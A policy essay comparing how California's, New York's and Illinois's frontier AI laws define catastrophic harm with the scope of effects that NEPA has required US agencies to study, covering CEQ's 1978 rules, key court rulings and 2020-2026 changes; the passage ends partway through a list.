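# Catastrophic-harm definitions in frontier AI laws compared with NEPA's analysis of effects

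## What a law's definition of harm decides

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the effects of their major projects before committing to them. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess those models for "catastrophic risk", and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Both kinds of law produce documents, but these differ greatly in length and scope. A federal agency's study of an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to about 3,600 pages, which Wedeking (2025) puts at roughly 41 pages per mile of track. The developer of a new AI model publishes a summary of its assessments of a few listed dangers.

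Part of that gap comes from supplementary material. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a law firm's account of the railway case, the study itself ran to 637 pages and the other 3,000 were added to it. Congress has since capped the main text at 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices. But even a 150-page railway study would cover a much wider subject than an AI developer's summary. The agency has to consider any significant environmental effect it can reasonably foresee from the railway, while the developer has to look only for harms that fit a definition that excludes a great many of them.

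### Which models and companies the state laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples of foundation models. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later training the developer uses to modify the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliated companies, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

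Illinois uses the same thresholds. New York originally based its threshold on computing power and then switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains (RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education).

It is hard to say how many models this threshold covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, took its figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing went into notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is probably an undercount, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used and outsiders can list only the models for which they can make a decent estimate.

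The laws give large frontier developers three core duties. A developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. It must assess its models for catastrophic risk under that framework and publish summaries of the assessments by the day it releases a new model. It must also report certain serious incidents to the state, and California requires these reports within 15 days of discovery.

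A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report the same incidents as a large one and publish some basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it does not have to produce an assessment. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

Only California's law is in force so far. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. The same firm calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models everywhere at once. If that is right,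 the other two states also leave out any harm that California's definition omits.

### What NEPA requires, and of whom

NEPA was the first federal statute to regulate by "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a summary by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies government procedure. The statute's current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), puts the duty to prepare these statements on "all agencies of the Federal Government", not on companies. A private project comes within NEPA when the federal government funds it or has to approve it. The Utah railway was studied because the group of counties proposing it needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator. A project's sponsor may draft the study, but the agency must check it independently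 and take responsibility for its contents.

The agency first works out how much study the project needs. Some decisions need none, for example those in a category the agency has already excluded, or those where it has no power to consider the environment. If the agency expects no significant effect, or can't tell, it writes an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages. If it can reasonably foresee a significant effect on "the quality of the human environment", it must write a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The EIS covers foreseeable effects, unavoidable harms, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including the effects of doing nothing. The agency must invite public comment when it announces that it will prepare an EIS, and the finished statement is public.

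After the study, the agency may still approve the project, because NEPA requires the study but does not restrict the decision. In the railway case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Supreme Court that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", a line that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes with approval. An agency that adequately describes serious damage to a river and then licenses the project has complied with NEPA.

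Releasing an AI model doesn't trigger NEPA review, because no federal agency has to approve the release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a way for the government to see models before release, but CSIS describes the scheme as voluntary. NEPA might apply to a data centre that needs a federal permit, but not to the model that runs inside it. NEPA therefore serves in this comparison as a five-decade example of what happens when a law requires somebody to study effects in general.

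SB 53 is also largely procedural and does not ban the release of dangerous models. New York's legislature put such a ban in the first version of its law, for models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that California has no equivalent. A large frontier developer in California must follow its own framework or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the company writes that framework itself. NEPA and SB 53 therefore mainly produce information, and the definition of harm determines what that information is about.

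### Five filters

Almost every duty in SB 53 depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so a harm outside that definition is also outside the scope of nearly all those duties. The framework is a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the assessments evaluate that risk. The act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the framework. The whistleblower rules protect an employee who warns of a public danger only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk or the company has broken the act.

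One can picture such a definition as a row of filters that a harm has to get through. SB 53 has five:

1. **Size.** The harm must include more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property lost or damaged.
2. **Kind.** Only death, serious injury and property count. A lost job doesn't register, and neither does a false belief, however many people end up with one.
3. **One incident.** The deaths, injuries or losses must all arise from a single incident.
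4. **Route.** The model must have done one of a few listed things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.
5. **Exclusions.** Some harms drop out even after passing the other four, among them harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere and harm from lawful federal activity. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as lost property.

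A harm has to pass all five tests, so the statute requires both the conduct and the damage. A generally careful explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum misreads this, listing the 50 casualties, the weapons help, the unsupervised crime and the escape from control as four alternatives. On that reading, a model that gave expert help with a nerve agent would fall within the definition however small the resulting harm.

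NEPA also limits which effects count, but much more loosely than frontier AI laws do. Effects must be "significant", but the law sets no numerical threshold. They must be effects on the human environment, which includes people's surroundings as well as wildlife and rivers. They can come about in any reasonably foreseeable way. For decades, agencies also had to add a project's effects to those of other projects, which is nearly the opposite of counting only harm from a single incident.

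The single-incident filter can exclude a very large harm that is made up of small ones. Suppose a swindler sets an AI agent to phone pensioners, pose as their bank and talk them into moving their savings. Over a year it takes $3,000 each from 400,000 people. The harm passes the size, kind and route filters, because the total is $1.2 billion, money is property, theft by false pretence is on the list of crimes, and nobody is supervising the calls. It fails the single-incident filter, because each call is a separate theft and the largest is worth $3,000. If the same agent had stolen $1.2 billion from one bank in one night, the harm would have passed.

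A prosecutor might contest this, because SB 53 doesn't define "incident" and directs courts to read the act liberally in light of its purposes. That leaves room to argue that one agent's year-long campaign is one incident, so the example is weakest when a single system does everything. The argument is much harder to make if a thousand unconnected gangs each run their own agent and steal a little over $1 million apiece, even though the pensioners lose just as much.

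Legislators have reasons to want narrow definitions of harm. A developer can test, before release, whether its model gives useful help with a pathogen. It's much less clear how it would test for the number of bookkeepers the model will put out of work, or what a regulator would do with the answer. NEPA is also a warning about vague duties. Wedeking, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business advocacy group, complains that Congress gave agencies so little guidance that judges made up the rules case by case, and that one can read the whole statute without learning what an EIS must contain. Wedeking is hostile to NEPA, but the railway case supports part of the complaint, since an appeals court found a 3,600-page EIS insufficient before the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

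American and European AI laws differ mainly in which harms they cover. The CSIS comparison found that they largely agree on what a developer must do: write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. But the European Union's rules also apply these duties to large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which no current US state bill covers.

### Three tests for "outside"

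The law covers the pensioners' case, since fraud is a crime everywhere in the United States. Saying that an effect of AI falls outside every regime can mean three different things, depending on which of the following tests the effect fails.

If no law's duty to assess covers an effect, no one has to look for it before the model is released. Developers do publish research on subjects that no statute mentions, and academics may study the effect too, but a company that prefers not to know is free not to investigate. The duty doesn't cover the pensioners' losses, at least under the state laws and on the natural reading of "single incident".

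The duty to report applies once something has happened. If an effect doesn't meet the reporting triggers, the developer doesn't have to tell any authority about it, even if it is under way and visible in the developer's own records. SB 53's duty to report is somewhat broader than its duty to assess, so the two can give different answers. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt, the developer must report it, although one injury is far below the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. The swindler's calls don't meet any of the reporting triggers, so they fall outside this duty too.

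The last test, later remedy, is whether any law offers redress once the harm is done. Far fewer effects fail it. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the act leaves everyone's existing legal rights in place, so a cheated pensioner can still go to the police or sue the thief. NEPA, by contrast, is strong on assessment but provides no compensation, and a successful challenge usually sends the agency back to redo its study. A right to redress may be of little use when the thief is abroad or the money is gone. These remedies also require a wrongdoer and a victim who can show what the wrongdoer took. Someone whose trade has slowly stopped paying because many firms each bought a little software may be unable to identify a wrongdoer or show that anything was taken.

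## NEPA's 1978 rules on environmental effects

An agency's duty under NEPA arises before anyone has come to harm, while the agency is still making up its mind. Congress set out the duty in section 102(2)(C) of the act. Whenever an agency proposed legislation or another major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", the responsible official had to write a detailed statement. The U.S. Code (2015) lists the statement's five subjects as they stood until Congress amended the act in 2023:

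1. the environmental impact of the proposed action
2. any harmful environmental effects the agency could not avoid if it went ahead
3. alternatives to the action
4. how short-term local uses of the environment bear on its long-term productivity
5. any irreversible commitments of resources the action would involve

Before issuing an environmental impact statement, the responsible federal official had to consult every federal agency with legal authority over the environmental effects or special expertise in them. The statement and the agencies' comments then went to the President and the public.

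At a Senate hearing in April 1969, witnesses, above all the Indiana University professor Lynton Caldwell, urged Congress to add an "action-forcing" mechanism, which became the impact statement, according to ACUS. The House version of the bill had no such mechanism.

Congress didn't specify how distant an effect could be and still count, or what made an effect significant. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which the same act had created within the Executive Office of the President, took on that work. It issued guidelines in 1970 and revised them in 1973. The Council on Environmental Quality (1978) wrote that it had always thought the guidelines left agencies no discretion, whereas ACUS calls the original ones nonbinding, though most agencies relied on them. In 1977 President Carter gave CEQ the power to issue binding regulations, which it published in November 1978. CEQ promised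 that they would reduce paperwork and delay and produce better decisions.

### The definitions

CEQ put its definitions in Part 1508 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government reprinted as the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010). Five of them determined how widely an agency had to look. They kept these section numbers until 2020:

| Term | Section | Meaning |
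|---|---|---|
| Human environment | 1508.14 | The natural and physical environment and people's relationship with it |
| Direct effects | 1508.8(a) | Effects the action causes at the same time and place |
| Indirect effects | 1508.8(b) | Effects the action causes later or farther away that are still reasonably foreseeable |
| Cumulative impact | 1508.7 | The action's effect when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them |
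| Significantly | 1508.27 | A judgement about context (the setting of the effect) and intensity (its severity) |

If a new motorway junction on the edge of a town is built over a marsh, the loss of the marsh is a direct effect. If the junction draws a shopping centre and a thousand houses to the surrounding fields over the next ten years, that growth is an indirect effect, and CEQ mentioned such growth explicitly. If winter salt from the junction runs into a stream that already receives salt from every other road in the valley, the resulting damage to the stream is a cumulative impact.

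CEQ treated "effects" and "impacts" as synonyms. Effects could be ecological, aesthetic, historic, cultural, economic, social or health-related, and good or bad. An agency that thought a project would do more good than harm might still have to write an EIS.

To judge whether an effect was significant, officials had to consider it in several settings, from the locality to society as a whole, and weigh ten factors that bore on its severity. These included public health, nearby wetlands and endangered species, as well as whether the effects were "highly uncertain" or involved "unique or unknown risks". Under the 1978 rules, uncertainty about a project's effects was therefore a reason to study it more closely. A fixed threshold like SB 53's 50 casualties is easier to apply, but it does not count uncertainty as a separate factor.

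These loose definitions gave opponents of projects much to argue about in court. They filed a very large number of lawsuits, claiming either that an agency should have written an EIS or that its EIS was inadequate. ACUS notes that after 45 years agencies still frequently lost, and that judges then halted the project until the agency complied.

### From proposal to study

An agency studied the effects of what CEQ called a proposal (1508.23). A proposal existed once the agency had a goal, was actively preparing to choose among ways of reaching it, and could meaningfully evaluate the effects. A proposal could exist without being declared, so an agency could not put off its duty by not calling its plan a proposal.

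The proposal also had to be for a major federal action (1508.18), which could be an official policy, plan or programme as well as an individual project. The word "major" had no meaning separate from "significantly", so a small permit with large effects qualified. Congress, the courts and the President did not count as federal agencies.

The agency next screened the action under section 1501.4 of the 1978 rules, reprinted in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Regulations For Implementing The Procedural Provisions Of The National Environmental Policy Act* (2005). It checked whether its own procedures already classed this sort of action as one that normally needed an EIS or one that normally needed no study. Actions in the second class were called categorical exclusions, and the procedures had to allow for extraordinary circumstances in which a usually harmless action might do serious damage.

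An action in neither class got an environmental assessment, which led either to an EIS or to a "finding of no significant impact", in which the agency gave its reasons for not preparing an EIS. If the action had no precedent, the agency had to let the public review that finding for 30 days before making a final determination.

An agency that went on to prepare an EIS had to decide what to put in it, a step called scoping (1501.7). It published a notice and invited other agencies, state and local governments, affected tribes, the project's sponsor and likely opponents to take part. The agency picked out the significant issues for in-depth study and briefly explained why the others didn't matter much.

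Scoping could also widen the study, because section 1508.25 required agencies to consider connected actions together. For example, an agency that planned to license a mine and build the only road to it was meant to cover both in one statement. Agencies were also meant to cover separate proposals together if their effects became significant in combination.

Agencies had to discuss each impact in the EIS in proportion to its significance. CEQ called the comparison of alternatives "the heart" of the document. The alternatives had to include doing nothing and any reasonable options that the agency had no power to carry out. The agency published a draft, took comments, and answered responsible opposing views in the final version. If significant new information turned up later, the agency had to write a supplement.

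CEQ wanted statements to be "analytic rather than encyclopedic" and normally under 150 pages, or under 300 for proposals of unusual scope or complexity (1502.7). Congress later made the same two figures hard limits, which suggests that agencies had paid them little attention. Agencies that expected to be sued over omissions had good reason to include everything.

### Twenty plants on one river

The cumulative-impact rule did the reverse of SB 53's single-incident rule. For example, suppose a river carries 50 cubic metres of water a second in a dry summer and its salmon need at least 35. A canning plant applies for a federal permit to take 1 cubic metre a second, or 2% of the summer flow. An agency that looked at this plant alone could reasonably find no significant impact.

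Suppose nineteen more plants apply over the following years and the agency treats each the same way, so that it writes twenty defensible findings. Together the plants take 20 cubic metres a second, or 40% of the flow. Once the sixteenth plant is running, 34 cubic metres a second remain in the river, which is too little for the salmon, although that plant uses no more water than the first.

Section 1508.7 ruled out this reasoning by requiring an agency considering the twentieth application to add that plant's 2% to the 38% that the others were already taking, and then ask whether 40% was significant. Section 1508.27 also barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts".

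The rule also covered future actions, but only those the agency could reasonably foresee. If all twenty applications were pending, the study of the first plant had to consider the full 40%. If only two others were pending, the total was 6%. If nobody else had shown interest in the river, the total was the first plant's own 2%, and the early permits would probably go through without an EIS. The rule therefore worked best for later plants, after much of the water had already been taken.

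Water use counted no matter who was taking the water. If ten of the twenty users were farms that pumped from their own land and needed no federal permit, no agency would have studied any farm's pumping on its own. Every farm's share would still have counted in the study of the next plant that needed a permit.

Agencies seem to have found cumulative effects hard to add up. ACUS lists CEQ guidance on the subject from 1997 and a second document from 2005 that covers only how to treat past actions.

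### Effects outside the rules

CEQ's 1978 rules included economic and social effects in their list of effects, but under the definition of the human environment (1508.14), those effects could not by themselves require an EIS. If an agency was writing an EIS anyway, and economic or social effects were interrelated with natural or physical ones, it had to discuss them all.

If an agency closes a payments office and 600 clerks lose their jobs, with no change to land, air or water, it does not have to prepare an EIS. Courts have ruled the same way in suits over job losses. If the agency instead approves a dam that floods a valley, the EIS must cover the farmers' lost income as well as the flooded fields. The EIS includes the farmers' losses because they come with a physical change, even if the clerks lose just as much money.

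In 1983 the Supreme Court held that NEPA itself requires the physical link, in a case about the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, one of the plant's two reactors had a serious accident while the other was shut for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the undamaged reactor closed while it considered a restart.

A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that the Commission had to study how a restart would affect people who had already lived through one accident. The group expected severe anxiety and related physical illness, and it expected the surrounding towns to decline as doctors, teachers and businesses stayed away. The appeals court agreed about psychological health, reasoning that NEPA covers effects on health, including psychological health.

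Everyone in the case accepted both of those premises. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that the argument was missing a step. NEPA covers effects on the *environment*, by which Congress meant the physical world, so an effect must have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a physical change. He compared this requirement to proximate cause in accident law, under which a defendant is not liable for every remote consequence of a careless act.

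The residents argued that the restart would create a risk of an accident, and that their perception of this risk would cause them distress. Rehnquist held that the risk and the perception of it were not physical: "A risk is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world." He also reasoned that agencies would have to acquire psychiatric expertise that they had no other use for, and would struggle to tell people made ill by fear from people who simply hated the decision. He thought objections to the decision itself belonged in politics.

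The Court excluded only the residents' fear of an accident. It called the effects of an accident, if one happened, "an entirely different case", and the Commission had studied several possible accidents. Justice William Brennan wrote in a short concurrence that NEPA does cover psychological injury, and he contrasted the residents' distress with injury that comes directly through the senses from a physical change.

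In Rehnquist's hospital example, the federal health department sets such strict standards that many adequate hospitals have to close, and patients suffer badly or die for lack of care. The department would not have to prepare an EIS on those deaths, because they would not follow from a change in the physical environment. The appeals court had thought the severity of the residents' suffering should matter, but Rehnquist answered that "the gravity of harm does not change its character."

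NEPA therefore also limited harms by how they came about, counting only those that came through land, air, water or some other part of the physical world. A change in people's beliefs with no physical cause did not count, however serious the consequences. This limit rests on the Court's defensible reading of one word in the statute, and it means that even the older, broader NEPA never imposed a general duty to study the consequences of federal decisions.

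CEQ's definition was also limited to actions "potentially subject to Federal control and responsibility", so a company that built a factory without federal money or a federal permit did not have to file anything under NEPA.

### The breeder reactor case

Within those limits, NEPA could apply to an entire technology. The leading example is *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, about the liquid metal fast breeder reactor. This reactor makes plutonium fuel from common uranium, which can't sustain a chain reaction itself. In about ten years, a typical one would make enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size.

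The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that ran the programme, was spending more than $100 million a year on it and expected total federal spending to pass $2 billion. President Nixon had promised a working demonstration by 1980. The AEC predicted that by 2000 US breeder reactors would have as much generating capacity as all the country's power stations had when it made the prediction.

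The AEC agreed that it had to write an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and it had already written two. It resisted writing one for the whole programme, arguing that NEPA was about particular facilities and that the programme's eventual effects were so remote and speculative that studying them would mean looking into a "crystal ball".

Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected the first argument, reasoning that an agency acts on the environment whenever its decision allows somebody else to do so, as when it grants a building permit. Developing a reactor design had the same effect, because utilities could not build breeders until the design existed. He also thought that waiting would defeat the purpose of the act. Once the government has spent heavily on a technology, that spending becomes a reason to use the technology, and alternatives that never got funding are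 no longer available to compare.

Timing was harder, and Wright said so. The trial judge had put the problem to the lawyers by starting from E = mc², when plainly nobody owed an impact statement, and ending with a thousand breeders across the country, when it would be much too late. Wright told agencies to weigh four things:

- how likely the technology was to succeed commercially, and how soon
- how much meaningful information already existed about its effects and those of its alternatives
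- how far the programme was committing resources and closing off other options
- how severe the effects would be if the technology did succeed

"NEPA requires predictions, but not prophecy," he wrote. Agencies still had to revisit the question regularly, perhaps every year, and give reasons whenever they decided it was too early.

All four considerations favoured requiring an impact statement for the breeder reactor programme. The AEC's own documents weakened its case most. It had published a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond 2000 and was using it to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Wright reasoned that if the forecasts were good enough for that purpose, similar forecasts of environmental harm were good enough for an impact statement. The AEC already expected about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years.

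The AEC had projected that 49 breeder plants would be built in the 1980s and 453 in the 1990s, but the United States never built anything close to that many. A 1973 study based on those figures would have described a future that didn't happen. Wright had partly allowed for this, since he thought one function of an impact statement was to point out what nobody knows. Still, the episode suggests limits to how much anyone can learn by assessing a technology decades ahead.

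The Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) observed that three years of litigation had dealt largely with separate projects, and that the decision turned attention to the earliest phases of policy and programme planning. The Supreme Court later limited the timing test in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), holding that judges could not weigh factors of their own to require an impact statement before an agency had made a proposal.

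Section 1502.4(c)(3) of the 1978 rules called for environmental impact statements on federal or federally assisted programmes to develop new technologies that could significantly affect the human environment. The agency had to finish the statement before investment in the programme was likely to restrict the alternatives.

The words "federal or federally assisted" mattered. NEPA applied to the breeder reactor because a federal agency was paying for it and planning its commercial use. If companies had developed the same reactor with their own money, the first federal decision to review under NEPA might have been the licence for an actual plant, years after the technology was developed.

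### The changes of 2020 and 2022

The 1978 definitions lasted until the Trump administration rewrote them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* (2020) was the first comprehensive revision in more than four decades, and the council said it would make reviews more efficient, effective and timely. It took effect on September 14, 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *CEQ Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions of NEPA*.

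Under the new definition of effects in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an effect no longer counted merely because it would not have happened without the project. This changed little, because *Metropolitan Edison* had already excluded some effects of that kind. The rest of the definition went further. Agencies were generally to ignore effects that were "remote in time, geographically remote, or the product of a lengthy causal chain". They were also to ignore effects they had no legal power to prevent. CEQ also repealed the definition of cumulative impact, which removed the rule under which the twentieth plant's 2% counted as 40%.

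Responding to the January 2020 draft, the Center for Progressive Reform argued that all these restrictions were aimed at climate change, which is slow, global and cumulative. It pointed out that ordinary pollution often has these traits too. For example, some chemicals cause cancer decades after exposure, and fertiliser from Midwestern farms kills marine life in the Gulf of Mexico.

The objection also has some logical force, because a distant or delayed effect can still be almost certain. Legal Planet's *Proximate Cause and Environmental Law* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, makes this point about the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which Congress added to the act in 2023. It argues that a reasonable person would not ignore a significant risk merely because it was far away or far in the future.

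Under the Biden administration, the Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022), in force from May 20 of that year, generally restored the provisions that CEQ had changed in 2020. These included the definitions of direct and indirect effects and of cumulative impacts, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*. The second Trump administration withdrew all of CEQ's NEPA regulations through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking* page.

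## The Uinta Basin Railway ruling and what NEPA covers now

CEQ's rules lapsed on April 11, 2025, and seven weeks later the US Supreme Court ruled on what NEPA itself requires agencies to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned the Uinta Basin Railway in Utah, whose main purpose was to carry oil. The justices had to decide whether a study of the railway also had to cover the drilling and refining of that oil.

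### The railway and its oil

The Uinta Basin holds large reserves of waxy crude oil. Because the oil thickens at ordinary temperatures, producers truck it out in heated tankers over narrow mountain roads. In 2020, seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board to approve a line connecting the basin to the national rail network, so that trains could carry the oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. Nearly all of the oil would pass through Eagle County, Colorado, on existing track close to the Colorado River.

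The Board published a draft study in October 2020, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and finished the study in August 2021. The study examined how the line would affect wetlands, land use, recreation, air quality and species such as the greater sage-grouse.

The Board gave the oil less attention. It forecast how many wells the railway might bring to the basin and estimated that the extra production would cause 0.04% to 0.1% of global emissions. Sweden and Ireland each emit about 0.1%. The Board stopped there because nobody had yet planned the wells or knew which refineries would buy the oil, and it regulated neither the wells nor the refineries. In December 2021 it approved the line, concluding that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the environmental harm. One member, Oberman, dissented because he thought the Board could refuse a railway over the drilling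 it would cause, especially when that drilling was the railway's "entire purpose".

Eagle County and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them. It held that more drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable effects of the railway, so the Board should have studied them properly, for instance by estimating refinery emissions in the regions likely to receive the oil. When the Board decides whether to license a railway, it asks whether the railway serves "public convenience and necessity", and the judges thought this test was broad enough to include harm from the oil. They threw out both the study and the approval. They also found errors in the Board's work on rail traffic and the Colorado River, but the Supreme Court agreed to hear only the question about wells and refineries.

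The Supreme Court reversed 8–0 on May 29, 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch did not take part. Kavanaugh wrote for five justices, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for herself and two others, agreeing with the result on narrower grounds.

### What the Court kept and what it removed

Kavanaugh's first reason was that the lower court had not deferred enough to the Board. He said that how much detail a study needs, which effects are significant and how far to trace them are mostly questions of fact and policy, and that judges should accept an agency's answers within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a court need not overturn a project's approval over a flawed study unless there is reason to think that a better one might have changed the agency's decision. Opponents had long been able to stop a project by finding a gap in its study, and the ruling makes that much harder.

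His second ground was about which effects count. He kept the idea that a project's own effects may matter far away or years later, and he removed any duty to study the effects of a separate project, even one that would not exist without the first. Applied to examples from the opinion, the rule works out as follows:

| Effect | Does NEPA require the agency to study it? |
|---|---|
| Soil from the railway's embankments washing into nearby water | Yes |
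| Run-off that harms fish many miles downstream | It can, and courts defer to the agency on how far to go |
| Drilling in the basin that the railway encourages | No |
| Extra refining on the Gulf Coast | No |
| Homes built beside a ski resort at the same time | Only if they form a single project with it, and courts defer to any reasonable answer |

Kavanaugh gave two reasons for excluding the effects of separate projects from review. A separate project breaks the close causal link that the Court had required in the Three Mile Island case. And the Board had no authority over wells or refineries, so it could not be the legal cause of their effects. He accepted that an agency might foresee such effects, but held that this didn't make it responsible for them.

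In the Uinta Basin Railway ruling, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an agency approving a highway, for example, need not consider a housing development that might someday be built nearby. CEQ's 1978 rules had required agencies to study this sort of growth as an indirect effect.

The Board had argued that other authorities would review the wells. That is a fair answer for a well that needs a federal permit, but a weaker one for the wells' combined emissions. Each new well adds a trivial amount to the world's emissions, so an authority that approves one well at a time has little reason to add them all up. The railway decision was a natural point at which to estimate the total. The Board did so voluntarily, but an agency in the same position may now leave the estimate out.

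### Justice Sotomayor's narrower reasoning

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had rested its decision too much on policy. In her view, NEPA exists to improve decisions, so an agency needs to study only the effects it could lawfully act on. The Board could not reject a railway because of its cargo. Railways are common carriers, which must carry any goods on reasonable request, and none of the 15 policies Congress told the Board to weigh concerns what happens to the goods afterwards.

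Justice Sotomayor relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen*, a 2004 case about Mexican trucks. The President had decided to let the trucks into the United States once a federal agency set up an application system. The new trucks would pollute, but the agency had no power to keep them out, so the Court held that the agency did not have to study the pollution.

The two opinions could lead to different results if Congress told the Board to refuse any railway whose cargo would do serious environmental harm. Sotomayor reasoned that an agency's duty to study effects grows with its power to prevent them, so the Board would then have to consider the drilling unless it could reasonably call the link too remote. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, the wells would still be a separate project, and that might be enough to leave them out.

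### The amended statute without CEQ's rules

Congress had already rewritten the list of subjects for an EIS in June 2023. The first subject changed from the environmental impact of the proposed action to its "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects." The amended list does not include the words "indirect" or "cumulative." Kavanaugh wrote that his analysis also applied to the amended act, so an EIS must cover only the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project itself.

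The 2023 amendments also gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement (EIS) and one year for the shorter environmental assessment. They require agencies to request public comment only on the notice announcing an EIS, not on a draft.

In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) concluded that it had to withdraw its rules because it no longer had the power to bind other agencies. That power came from President Carter's 1977 order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, and NEPA itself only gives CEQ the job of advising and consulting. CEQ received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and did not change its decision.

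Opponents replied that Congress had accepted CEQ's authority by citing its rules in many later statutes and by copying parts of them into NEPA in 2023. CEQ answered that Congress had merely legislated while Carter's order was in force. In 1989 the council's chairman, Alan Hill, had already asked the Senate for explicit rulemaking power because regulations resting on an executive order were "always subject to challenge".

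Litigation over that power has so far settled little. In *Iowa v. CEQ*, a federal court in North Dakota ruled that the Council on Environmental Quality never had it. The Eighth Circuit vacated that ruling on July 29, 2025, because the case had become moot on appeal. The council says the order changed nothing, since the council had already removed the rules. The next disputes will probably concern individual agencies' own procedures. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to expect lawsuits over the scope of these looser procedures.

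### What agencies do instead

Each agency now writes its own NEPA procedures. The Departments of Energy, Defense, Agriculture and Transportation and the Army Corps of Engineers issued new ones around the start of July 2025. The Energy Department now relies on guidance, which an agency can change more quickly than a regulation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

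The Interior Department, which manages much of the federal government's land, finalized its revised NEPA rules on February 24, 2026. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations and ended the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative effects. Most of the remaining procedures are in a handbook. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) calls the three categories "artificial distinctions" that appear nowhere in the statute. Interior's bureaus now ask whether an effect is reasonably foreseeable and has a reasonably close causal relationship to the proposed action. They may, but need not, analyse the effects of separate projects if that would help them decide, and they must record where they set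 the limits of their analysis.

Interior maintains that the scope of required study hasn't changed. But its own Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which runs dams and water supplies in the western states, told its staff in a memo to drop the "outdated" terms in order "to focus and narrow the effects analysis". Both accounts can be true if staff used to study more than the law required, which is roughly what Kavanaugh thought had happened. Even so, the studies will contain less for the people who relied on them.

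Under the 1978 rules, an agency reviewing the twentieth plant on the salmon river had to judge all twenty plants' water use together. Interior now wants its bureaus to concentrate on the change the new plant would make, a fall in the flow from 31 to 30 cubic metres a second. A careful official would still notice that the river was already too low. But the bureau now treats the earlier plants as background conditions, and it leaves out other companies' pending applications unless it chooses to count them.

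Several smaller changes work in the same direction:

- Interior now treats the word "major" in "major federal action" as a separate test, so a small permit with large effects may no longer need a study.
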